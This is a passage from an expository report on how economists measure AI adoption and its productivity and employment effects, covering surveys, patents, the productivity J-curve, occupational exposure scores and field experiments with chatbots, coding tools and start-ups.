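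Firms in Italy that used AI also expected smaller increases in their own prices than other firms did. That would be consistent with lower costs, but managers' forecasts don't show that customers have paid less.

### Patents and robots as substitutes for data on use

Patents identify firms that invent AI. In *Quantifying the Impact of AI on Productivity and Labor Demand* (2020), Alderucci, Branstetter and colleagues used machine learning to find AI patents and linked them to US Census records. Employment grew 25% faster and revenue grew 40% faster at firms with AI inventions than at comparable firms. Output per worker seemed to rise too.

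Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a similar result from a study of European firms from 2000 to 2016. Sales grew significantly more at firms with at least one granted AI patent than at firms that had applied for AI patents but received none. This comparison is better than one with all other firms because both groups had tried to invent something. But patent offices grant patents for new inventions, and firms capable of such inventions may also grow faster for other reasons.

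These results also depend on which patents researchers classify as AI, and they provide little information about how much customers benefit. If a software company sells a patented forecasting method to fifty retailers, its sales growth may not reflect how much the retailers gain, if anything.

Other researchers have used industrial robots as a proxy for AI, mainly because robots are easy to count and good public data on them exist. One of the best-known studies, *Robots at Work* by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018), covers robot use by industry in several countries from 1993 to 2007. It found that labour productivity rose more where the number of robots grew faster relative to the amount of work.

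That is useful evidence about robots but poor evidence about AI as most people now understand it. The data end five years before deep learning became commercially promising, and most industrial robots of the time repeated movements that people had programmed, so they were more like the retailer's returns chatbot than its demand forecast. Czarnitzki and colleagues note that AI-based robots are only a small fraction of the AI that firms use. Babina and colleagues found that the link between AI staff and growth did not change when they allowed for firms' investment in robotics, which suggests that the two measures capture different things.

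The table applies these measures to three of the imaginary retailer's systems, assuming its own staff built the demand forecast. The survey classifications are partly guesses about how a manager would answer.

| Measure | Returns chatbot | Demand forecast | Product-text subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI staff (Babina and colleagues) | No | Yes | No |
| German survey | Possibly, as a knowledge-based system | Yes | Probably |
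| French survey | No | Yes | No |
| Italian survey | Possibly | Yes, if the manager thinks it important | Yes, if the manager thinks it important |
| AI patents | No | Only if the retailer patents it | No |
| Robots | No | No | No |

### The productivity J-curve

Several researchers have found that productivity gains from AI arrive late or not at all. Besides the American results for 2010 to 2018, Czarnitzki and colleagues cite a Finnish study, based on job advertisements, that found gains only at large firms and at least three years after adoption. A possible reason is the productivity J-curve. In this theory, measured productivity falls after firms adopt a general-purpose technology and later rises above its old level, so its graph resembles the letter J.

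Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the theory in *The Productivity J-Curve*, which concerns investments that accounts do not record, such as new procedures and training. Suppose the retailer's 100 employees normally produce €10 million of output a year. When it introduces a demand forecast, ten of them spend a year cleaning data, rewriting the ordering procedures and training colleagues. Output falls to €9 million, so measured output per worker falls by 10%. But if the new way of working these ten employees created is worth €1 million, the firm's total output, including that investment, is still €10 million.

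The next year, all 100 employees return to their usual work and the new procedures raise output to €11.5 million. Statisticians would then record a 15% improvement on the original level. Some of that improvement is the return on an investment they never counted, so they overstate productivity growth after understating it earlier.

The most detailed evidence comes from US manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a Census Bureau survey they had helped design. The survey covered factories in 2021 and defined AI as a system that can perceive and learn about its environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. In *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that 22.8% of about 28,500 factories used at least some AI.

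That figure depends on how AI is defined. It includes factories that reported AI either as a technology, such as machine vision, or in a business function, such as quality control. When the researchers counted only the technologies on an earlier Census list, the adoption rate fell to 13%. In response to a separate question, nearly 65% of factories reported using predictive analytics, meaning forecasts from statistical models. Many people would call some of this software AI, so a broader definition could have nearly tripled the original figure.

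After the researchers adjusted for differences such as size, management and the value of equipment, one standard deviation more AI use in factories went with 1.33% lower total factor productivity. Before these adjustments, factories that used more AI looked more productive, because they tended to have more equipment. Without good data on equipment, researchers could easily attribute output from the machines to AI.

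McElheran and colleagues also tried to isolate the effect of AI itself. Because expertise makes AI easier to adopt, they compared factories whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with factories whose managers did not. This comparison implies that one standard deviation more AI lowers productivity by about 44%. An April 2025 version put the loss at about 60 percentage points. The difference may be mostly in the units, since the later estimate is a logarithmic change of −0.587, which equals a 44% fall.

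The 44% estimate applies only to factories that adopted AI because they did not lack the expertise, and would not have adopted it otherwise. They made up about 3% of the sample and were much less likely than average to be highly digitised. Even for them, the estimate is fragile. Factories without the reported skills gap used only about 8% more AI, so the method divides a small difference in productivity by a small difference in AI use. Any other reason why these factories were slightly less productive would therefore make the effect of AI look very large. If the 8% means 0.08 standard deviations, a productivity difference of less than 5% is enough to produce the whole result.

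The researchers tested for such reasons by looking at workshops that make products to individual orders and at firms with a single factory. In both groups, the skills gap did not predict AI use. It did not predict productivity either, as expected if expertise affects productivity only through AI. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because those factories may differ from the others in many ways.

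Evidence of a smaller loss is more convincing. McElheran and colleagues compared each of about 55,000 manufacturing firms in 2012 with the same firm in 2017. They found that an increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall in performance of around 2%. Comparing each firm with itself removes the effect of permanent differences between firms, such as consistently good management, but not the effect of other changes that happened at the same time as the AI investment.

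The losses also seem to be real, and not just gaps in the accounts, which is how the original theory explained them. Factories that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Older factories stopped using some methods that had worked well, such as telling employees about production targets and having them review performance figures. The researchers estimate that dropping these methods explains about half of the productivity loss at older factories.

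For the rising part of the curve, the researchers followed firms that already used AI in 2017. By 2021 these firms had grown faster in sales, employment and output per worker. But the comparison includes only firms that survived. If AI projects had ruined some of the weaker firms, the average for the survivors would look better than the average outcome of adopting AI. The researchers also did not know what year each firm started using AI, so they assembled the J from different groups of firms instead of following the same firms through the fall and the rise.

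A serious objection to the J-curve is that people can use it to explain away any disappointing result. They can say firms are on the way down the curve if productivity falls, at the turning point if it stays flat, and on the way up if it rises. When most executives report no effect from AI, a believer in the J-curve can reply that it is too early. Imas suggests in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the economy "may be on the descending portion" of the curve. That is possible, but the same figures would appear if AI had little effect on productivity.

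The theory can be tested if its supporters commit to predictions in advance. Researchers could follow firms from a known adoption date, include those that close, and state beforehand how many years the recovery should take. They could also record the hours that staff spend on training and reorganisation. Firms that invest more of this time should have a deeper initial fall and a larger later gain, whereas a failed technology would produce only the fall. The curve should also be shallow for tools that require little reorganisation, so a J-curve would be a poor explanation if the retailer's subscription for product texts still had no effect after five years.

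Babina, He and Jiang found gains after 2018 but none in the decade before, which fits the theory of delayed returns. A stricter test would be whether the firms that invested most before 2018 gained most afterwards. If the gains went mainly to firms that had invested recently, better technology would be a more likely explanation than delayed returns.

Market values offer a quick but imperfect way to estimate capital that company accounts don't record. In the 2010 to 2018 data, firms that invested in AI became more valuable without becoming more productive, as we would expect if investors could see that capital. But investors can also be wrong about AI, particularly when companies mislead them.

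### AI washing

Companies sometimes exaggerate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced a settlement with Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto. The commission found that from 2019 to 2023 Delphia had falsely claimed, sometimes in official filings, to use AI and machine learning to analyse its clients' data and choose investments. Delphia agreed to pay a penalty of $225,000 without admitting or denying the findings.

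A researcher who identified AI users by searching company filings could have counted Delphia as one. Researchers often use filings, press releases and earnings calls because they are public and cover many years, but these documents record what a company wants investors to believe.

If exaggeration is unrelated to how well firms perform, it makes the effect of AI look smaller, as other misclassification does. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 4%. If 70% of the firms that mention AI use it, and 20% of the other firms do, the measured difference between the two groups is 4% × (0.7 − 0.2), or 2%. If AI washing then spreads until only half of the firms that mention AI use it, the difference falls to 1.2%. AI would seem to have become less effective, even though it still raises output per worker by 4% in the firms that use it.

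But exaggeration may well be related to performance. A struggling company might announce an AI strategy to reassure its shareholders, which would make AI look harmful. A successful start-up might do the same to raise money for an expansion it had already planned, which would make AI look better than it is.

Studies of share prices have a further problem, because a company's claim to use AI can itself affect the price. If investors believe a false announcement and the share price rises by 5%, a researcher would find that AI raised the company's value by 5%, when the estimate is correct only as a measure of the announcement's effect.

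Staff records are harder for a company to inflate than job advertisements. A company can advertise for AI specialists and never hire any, but to raise its count in staff records it has to employ people whose work involves specific skills such as TensorFlow. This is partly why Babina and colleagues preferred career histories. But employees write those histories themselves, often to impress their next employer, so they also have a reason to mention machine learning.

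## Scores of how exposed each occupation is to AI

Staff records and company accounts rarely show whether a firm has bought AI. When researchers cannot observe AI use, they often turn to exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Most of these scores rely on O\*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks and skills of roughly a thousand occupations. Researchers who know which occupations a firm employs can then score the firm without surveying it.

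Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Jobs*, wanted to study workplaces that use AI, but they could detect that use only when an employer advertised for AI specialists. They therefore scored each workplace's exposure to AI from its mix of occupations in 2010 to 2012, before such advertisements became common.

### From an occupation's score to a firm's

Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, weights each occupation by its share of the firm's payroll:

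firm's score = sum over all occupations of (share of payroll × occupation's score)

Suppose the imaginary retailer's head office and warehouse employ five copywriters at €60,000 a year and twenty warehouse workers at €35,000. The copywriters receive 30% of the €1 million payroll. If copywriters score 0.8 and warehouse workers 0.1, the firm's score weighted by pay is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.31. Weighting by the number of people would give a lower score, 0.24, because the copywriters are better paid and so make up a smaller share of the staff than of the payroll.

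Agyekum uses payrolls from 2019 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. The date matters because adopting AI can change who is on a firm's payroll. If the retailer replaced all its copywriters with a language model, its score based on the new payroll would fall to 0.1, and it would look barely exposed despite its heavy use of AI.

The retailer's score of 0.31 shows that AI could affect a substantial part of its work, but the score would be the same if its copywriters had never tried a language model.

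Exposure also leaves open whether employment will rise or fall. Acemoglu and colleagues model a workplace where AI fully replaces people in the exposed tasks. For staff other than AI specialists, they derive:

change in employment = exposure × (−1 + (demand elasticity × pass-through − 1) × cost saving)

The −1 represents the work that people lose to AI. The rest represents extra work from higher sales, which depends on how much AI cuts the cost of the exposed tasks, how much of the saving reaches customers as lower prices, and how strongly customers respond. Suppose exposure is 10%, customers receive the full saving (a pass-through of 1), and a 1% price cut raises sales by 3% (a demand elasticity of 3). Employment then falls by 6% if AI cuts the cost of the exposed tasks by 20%, but rises by 2% if it cuts that cost by 60%.

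### What each score counts as AI

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (Webb, 2019) compares verb-object pairs in the text of patents with those in descriptions of what people do at work. If many AI patents contain a pair such as "predict demand", an occupation whose tasks include predicting demand gets a high score. Brookings' *How patents can tell us what jobs AI is poised to disrupt* reports that the data cover 16,400 patents and 8,000 such pairs.

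Webb found that the jobs exposed to robots are mostly low-wage, those exposed to software mostly middle-wage, and those exposed to AI mostly high-wage. To check the scoring method, Webb applied it to software and industrial robots and found that employment and wages had fallen in the occupations with high scores. This supports the method for those older technologies, but AI may not affect exposed jobs in the same way.

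Felten, Raj and Seamans, in *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence*, start from human abilities instead. According to slides by Seamans (2024), they asked people on an online marketplace for small jobs how each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition, relates to 52 abilities, such as manual dexterity. They then took the weight of each ability in about 800 occupations from O\*NET.

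*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) covers only language models and software built on them. Human raters and the language model GPT-4 judged whether these could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. In the most common version of the score, a task gets 1 if a language model alone is enough, 0.5 if it needs added software, and 0 otherwise. About 15% of US work tasks met the time-saving threshold with a language model alone, and 47 to 56% did with added software.

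*GPTs are GPTs* claims in its title that language models are general-purpose technologies. Its scores only partly support this claim, since they show that many sectors could use the models but not whether those sectors actually use them.

In March 2026 Anthropic published a score called "observed exposure", based partly on conversations with its Claude models. A task counts if Eloundou's team rated it as feasible and people use Claude for it often enough at work. Tasks that Claude automates get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. In computing and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but observed exposure was 33%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, scored zero.

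| Score | What counts as AI | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Webb | Techniques in AI patents | Uses that nobody patents |
| Felten and colleagues | Ten applications of AI | Uses outside those ten |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Language models, alone or with added software | Predictive AI, such as a demand forecast |
| Anthropic | Claude | Other companies' models |

### Do the scores predict which firms use AI?

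Acemoglu and colleagues applied three scores to the same US workplaces for 2010 to 2018: Webb's, an early version of Felten's, and a third that rates how suitable tasks are for machine learning. A workplace one standard deviation higher on Felten's score posted about 15% more job advertisements for AI specialists. Webb's score also predicted these advertisements, but the third predicted them much less clearly. Hiring for other jobs fell at workplaces that were exposed according to Felten's score. Most calculations with Webb's score also showed a fall, but those with the third score did not.

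Babina's team, by contrast, found that firms with more AI staff increased their employment. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that the measures may explain the difference. A firm with many exposed jobs doesn't necessarily hire specialists to develop new products, so both results could be right.

Advertisements are only indirect evidence of use. Pulito and colleagues used the Danish survey answers to test the scores against what firms reported. They scored 2,799 firms by their workers' occupations in 2015 and compared firms in the same industry and province, controlling for size, revenue and other characteristics. The table shows how many percentage points more likely a firm was to use core AI in 2023 or 2024 if its score was one standard deviation higher. The standard error indicates how much each estimate could vary by chance.

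| Score | Basis | Change in probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb (2019) | Patents | +0.7 | 2.0 |
| Felten and colleagues (2018) | Benchmarks | −2.8 | 1.8 |
| Felten and colleagues (2021) | Benchmarks | +6.9 | 3.8 |
| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | Language models | +3.8 | 2.6 |
| Engberg and colleagues (2024) | Benchmarks, updated yearly | +8.9 | 3.2 |

Pulito and colleagues conclude that scores based on AI's progress on benchmarks do better than those based on patents or language models, but the evidence is fairly thin. Only the estimate for the Engberg score is statistically significant at the 5% level, and three of the four researchers who ran the comparison helped to create that score. Felten's 2018 score also uses benchmarks, yet its estimate has the wrong sign. The estimates for Felten's 2021 score and Eloundou's are too imprecise to rank one above the other. The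 researchers' model explained about 21% of the variation in adoption whichever score they used, so the choice made little difference to how well it predicted an individual firm's answer.

The outcome was also the use of core AI, which excludes generative AI. Eloundou's score concerns language models, so there was no particular reason to expect it to predict which factories inspect parts with cameras. Pulito and colleagues suggest that the weaker scores may reflect frontier innovations without immediate business applications. That is hard to believe of language models, since about half the firms in their own 2024 survey used generative AI.

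The ranking could well change if the outcome were use of generative AI. Danish firms with many graduates from outside science and engineering were more likely to use it, and many of these graduates write and analyse documents, tasks that Eloundou's score rates as highly exposed. A complete reversal between Eloundou's score and Felten's 2021 score is less likely, because Agyekum found a correlation of 0.848 between them across 889 occupations. The 2024 survey has the answers needed to test this, but from only about half as many firms.

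### Credit for software that nobody has built

Eloundou's score gives half credit to tasks that a language model could speed up only with extra software. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, show how much the score depends on the credit given to these tasks. If workers in an occupation spend 20% of their time on tasks that a language model can speed up alone and 50% on tasks that need extra software, the occupation's score is 0.2 with no credit for the second group, 0.45 with half credit and 0.7 with full credit.

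The table shows the number of US workers, in millions, in occupations that score above 0.5. For the new ratings, seven openly available language models scored each task using recent news, research and information about working conditions. Tasks that depend on interpreting images get the same partial credit as those that need extra software.

| Credit | 2023 ratings by GPT-4 | New ratings |
|---|---|---|
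| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 |

With the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers varies more than thirteenfold between the rows, although the jobs are the same. The new ratings give a higher number of exposed workers when the credit is low and a lower number when it is high. One reason is that the new raters assumed a 2026 system that can browse the web and use ordinary office software, so some tasks no longer need anything extra. They were also much less willing to assume that missing software would become available.

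Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle how much credit an exposure score should give to tasks that need extra software. That is true of a score meant to describe the present, but data can show how many of the tasks that needed extra software in 2023 a standard product can handle now.

The scores also depended on the raters' instructions. Without the news, working conditions and a requirement to break each task into steps, the same seven models' ratings put 69.0 million workers above 0.5 at half credit, compared with 39.0 million when these were included. When the researchers also adjusted the ratings to match Claude use, the number fell to 30.1 million. Under the adjusted ratings, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86. A government that used such scores to decide who gets retraining would therefore help quite different groups depending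 on the instructions and the adjustment.

### Scores that depend on who uses a chatbot

Conversation logs record what people do, but chatbot users are not a representative sample of workers. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, report that computing and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of US employment, but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its use through business software. If a large law firm signed up for Claude, the exposure score for paralegals could rise even though their work had not changed.

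The scores also shift over time. Between Anthropic's first release of data, from December 2024, and its fifth, from February 2026, 41.8% of occupations moved to a different quarter of the ranking. Most moved only to an adjacent quarter, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.85, but the shift still affected results. Yin and Ogut estimated how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. For the same workers and with the same method, one standard deviation more exposure was associated with 0.12 percentage points lower employment using the earliest consumer data and 0.22 points lower using the latest data.

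Yin and Ogut attribute the shift mainly to a change in who used Claude, particularly after the launch of the programming tool Claude Code. Claude's abilities also improved greatly over those fourteen months, so comparing releases cannot separate the two explanations. Their comparison of consumer and business use within the same release is more informative because the models were the same. Estimates from consumer data suggested that exposure reduced employment, while those from business data had the opposite sign but were not statistically significant.

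A proposed correction weights occupations by their share of the workforce instead of their share of conversations. With this correction, the estimated fall in employment shrank by 93% for a score based on Claude and by 42% for one based on Microsoft's Copilot. The occupations ranked most exposed changed from statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries to customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers. But these are very large occupations. The number of cashiers in a country does not affect how much AI could help each of them, so the correction may replace one distortion with another.

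Mouchel and colleagues point out that a task GPT-4 rated as unexposed in 2023 counts as zero in Anthropic's score, no matter how often people now use Claude for it. The score can therefore miss some of the newest uses of AI, including those that agents have made possible.

### Exposure to agents

Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measure exposure to agents without using occupations. They used data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models and handles about 2% of the world's AI use. They counted use as agentic when a model ended its response by calling an external tool, for example to run code or search a database. The agentic share of use rose from 8.5% in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

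The researchers then estimated how each listed US company's share price moved in weeks when agentic use grew quickly, after allowing for movements in the overall stock market. A company has high exposure if its shares tend to do well in those weeks. Exposure one standard deviation higher predicted 2.1% lower growth in job advertisements over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. The slowdown was concentrated in less senior jobs.

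A second test used the release of Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025. Companies with higher exposure just before the release had 4.7% lower growth in advertisements over the next six months, and their advertisements had not followed a clearly different trend beforehand. When the researchers instead scored companies by their occupations, none of the three scores (Eloundou's, Webb's and Anthropic's) was a statistically significant predictor once they controlled for industry and company characteristics.

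This does not show that the older scores rate occupations wrongly. The slowdown also appeared when Borri and colleagues compared companies advertising for the same occupation. An occupational score cannot explain differences between those companies, because a paralegal has the same score at every company. Some employers may have started using agents before others.

Share prices are an uncertain guide to which employers those were. Borri and colleagues found that highly exposed companies were more likely to mention AI agents in later official filings, which suggests that the measure partly reflects use. But each estimate rests on only about 26 weeks of prices, and investors may have been reacting to something else that happened as agentic use grew. Also, a software company whose shares fall whenever agentic use jumps, because customers can now build its product themselves, would count as having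 low exposure.

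## Experiments and trials with particular AI tools

Exposure scores estimate what AI could do in a job. To measure what a particular tool does, researchers give it to some workers or firms and compare them with others who don't have it. If they assign the tool at random, the two groups should be otherwise alike, so the advantages of better-run firms don't distort the result. The researchers also know which software they are testing, so they don't need to define AI.

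### What one comparison establishes

Suppose the imaginary retailer gives a text-writing tool to a randomly chosen half of its copywriters in March. They write 23 product texts a day, while the others write 20. This version of the tool therefore raised output of product texts by 15% in March, compared with whatever the other copywriters were using. If some of them were using a free chatbot, the gain over unaided writing is probably larger. The result does not support the general claim that "AI raises productivity by 15%", because the experiment did not test demand forecasts, ordering agents or future years.

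Results varied widely within the online retailer that Fang and colleagues studied, even with the same technical team and in the same nine months. Sales rose by 16.3% with the chatbot but did not detectably change with AI-written advertising. In two other experiments, sellers won 15% more of their disputes over reversed card payments, and customers' satisfaction with translated live chats rose by 5.2%. Because the experiments measured different outcomes, it is hard to say what an average of these numbers would mean.

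### Averaging 45 studies

A meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, has to average such numbers anyway. Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, searched for papers that mentioned generative AI, large language models, ChatGPT or Copilot together with productivity, performance, quality or quantity. A study of demand forecasts or factory robots would not normally match, so the result concerns only generative AI. They also left out studies that compared people against software that worked without substantial human help, which excludes many of the ways firms now use AI agents.

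They found 45 suitable studies and could calculate percentage changes for 41 of them. Those 41 studies gave 1,161 estimates, with a median gain of 14.7%. About one in six estimates was zero or negative. The overall average depends on how the estimates are combined.

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all estimates | 26.2% |
| One true effect for every tool and task | 1.5% |
| Effects differ between estimates | 18.9% |
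| Effects differ, and estimates from one study are related (preferred) | 16.7% |
| Preferred method with a first correction for publication bias | 7.4% |
| Preferred method with a second correction | 16.7% |

The 1.5% is easy to dismiss, because chance explains almost none of the variation between the estimates. The effects differ between tools and tasks. Publication bias is a more serious problem. If researchers tend not to publish results that show no effect, small and imprecise studies will appear mostly when they happen to find large gains. Both corrections estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, but the first assumes that the bias grows in proportion to a study's standard error, and the second assumes that it grows in proportion to the square of that error.

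Coupé and Wu favour the second correction on theoretical grounds and conclude that the average gain is about 17%. But the first correction fits the data better by the statistical measure they used to choose their preferred method, so any average between 7% and 17% would be defensible.

Most of the studies were experiments, and eight used events such as Italy's ban on ChatGPT as "quasi-experiments". Coupé and Wu found larger effects in the experiments when they measured effects by partial correlation, which describes how closely AI use and results go together after allowing for other factors, but no significant difference when they measured effects in percentage terms. A correlation is higher when there is little other variation, for instance because everybody does the same task under the same conditions, so the experiments may have produced higher correlations even if the tools were no more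 useful in them.

The kind of outcome measured may matter more. Gains averaged 22.5% for quantity or speed and 8.0% for quality, although the difference could be due to chance.

### The customer-support assistant

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), an early study that is still among the best known, examined a conversational assistant for 5,172 customer-support workers. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with colleagues still waiting for it. According to Ito's (2025) reading notes on the study, also titled *Generative AI at work*, the assistant used GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. It suggested replies, and the workers decided whether to follow them.

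Workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with the assistant. In a November 2023 revision of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the average gain at 14% and the gain for novices at 34%. Less experienced and less skilled workers also gave better answers. The most experienced and skilled workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

The likely explanation is that the software had learned from the conversations of the most productive workers and passed their methods on to everyone else. The best workers had little to gain from suggestions based on what they already did.

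Later research partly supports these findings. Of the 26 studies in Coupé and Wu's collection that reported who benefited most, 16 found that people with less skill or experience did. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found signs that generative AI can disrupt top performers' work. It also notes that the earlier study covered technical support for businesses, where conversations are relatively long and complex. The 15% figure may not apply to a shop whose customers mostly want to track a parcel.

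### More code, but how much more software?

Programmers leave detailed records, so researchers can follow their work from the first line of code to the finished product. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined randomised trials at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Across 4,867 developers, access to a tool that suggests code completions raised output by an estimated 26%, though the margin of error puts the effect anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Two studies from 2026 cover newer tools, but neither could assign them at random.

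*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company roughly met its target.

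AI use accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, and adjusted for changes that affected all developers in the same month. Their main estimate is a 46% gain in output at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%. The statistical support for these lower estimates is weak, and the methods may understate a gain that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may be because more productive developers use more AI.

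Developers do not seem to have responded to the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, and the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review spread. Developers did not reverse changes more often than before, which is encouraging, but some faults take longer to appear. The company's spending on Claude Code, one of its AI tools, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

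Pull requests are still an intermediate product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured several stages of work by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. It covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by about 40%. Adding the first kind of agent brought the total increase to 140%, and adding the second brought it to 180%. The table gives developers' output after they had adopted all three, as a multiple of what it would have been without them.

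| Stage | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to publish. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows what this implies:

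output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 follows from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited code would raise output to no more than 1.26.

The comparison group consisted of similar developers in the same calendar week a year earlier, so other changes during that year could have influenced the results. The researchers found no sign of this when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Releases are also an imperfect measure of output, because a team that publishes every month may put more into each release. But the evidence from app stores is consistent with the results. The number of new apps rose moderately in four large marketplaces, while total use of new apps in their first three months did not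 rise in any of the four.

The doubling at He's company is therefore weak evidence of how much more its customers received. If the company's later stages resemble those on GitHub, customers probably received much less than twice as much.

### Trials with whole firms

A more direct test is to help some firms use AI and see whether they earn more. The largest reported gain comes from *Mapping AI into Production*, a 2026 paper by Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning about 515 start-ups in a training programme. Every firm received access to leading AI models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. Buteau writes in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that 255 randomly chosen firms attended weekly workshops on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The other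 260 had workshops on general entrepreneurship.

After ten weeks, the firms in the AI workshops had found 44% more uses for AI than the other firms and were 18% more likely to have paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. Since both groups had AI, these differences are the effect of learning where to use it. This fits the evidence on programmers, which shows that a faster tool helps more if the firm also changes the steps around it.

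The revenue figure is less reliable than the others. Only about a third of the firms had any revenue at the start, and the gains were largest in the top tenth. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme. If the average revenue in a group of 255 were $2,000, a dozen extra successes of that size would nearly double it. Kim, Kim and Koning (2025) registered revenue as a secondary outcome of the trial in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress and survival after six months.

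The firms in the AI workshops also sought 39.5% less outside investment, possibly because AI let them grow more cheaply. But the figure is based on founders' plans, and some founders may just have been copying a company they had studied as an example of how to delay raising venture capital.

A trial in Kenya found no such average gain. Researchers recruited 640 small business owners, in trades such as food and car washing, and gave half of them a WhatsApp adviser that ran on the language model GPT-4, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*. The trial lasted from May to November 2023. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those who had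 been doing well may have done over 15% better.

This is the reverse of the pattern in customer support. Both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they acted on different parts of it. A support worker gets a suggested answer to a specific problem, whereas a business owner has to judge which of several plausible ideas suits the business, and that judgement is harder for an assistant to pass on than a good answer.

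More evidence should follow from poorer countries. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* registers a trial with 600 firms, and *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (2026) registers one in Tanzania. *AI Training for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Balmaceda and Ronconi, 2025) describes a plan to test an online course in Chile that teaches generative AI along with stock management, record-keeping and financial planning. Unless the comparison group gets the same business lessons without AI, a rise in profits could come from better bookkeeping.

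### Why a firm may not notice the gain

Most executives report that AI has had no effect on their firm's productivity. This can be true even if the experiments are right, partly because the tasks in an experiment are a small part of what a firm does:

time saved across the firm = share of working time spent on the task × share of that time in which people use the tool × (1 − 1/(1 + gain))

Suppose product texts take up 10% of the retailer's working time, and the copywriters use the tool for half of those texts. If the tool makes the copywriters 17% faster, each text they write with it takes about 14.5% less time. The firm saves 10% × 50% × 14.5%, or about 0.7% of its working time, which an executive could easily miss.

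Data on actual use give figures of a similar kind. Workplace Insight's *Meh. Generative AI in the workplace is delivering modest returns* reports on a study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations such as accounting and software development. Those who used AI chatbots saved 3% of their time on average. A 17% gain in speed on about a fifth of their work would produce about that saving. Imas adds that experimenters often tell participants to use the tool and train them to do so. Ordinary employees may have the same tool but rarely open it.

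Each experiment also tests one product, whereas the executives answer for all of their firm's AI. The gains may take time to appear in firms' accounts, too. Baslandze and colleagues describe adoption as "widespread but shallow", mostly through subscriptions, and think that revenue is lagging behind productivity. Firms that reorganise more deeply may even lose output at first, as McElheran and colleagues found in factories. Of these explanations, the small share of work affected has the best support, because it doesn't depend on gains that have yet to arrive.

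### Why a 2023 result does not describe a 2026 agent

The customer-support assistant suggested replies for a person to send. An AI agent in 2026 can look up the order, apply the returns policy, issue the refund and write to the customer. If no worker handles the case, issues resolved per worker-hour is no longer a sensible measure. The firm instead needs to know the cost per case and how often the agent makes a mistake.

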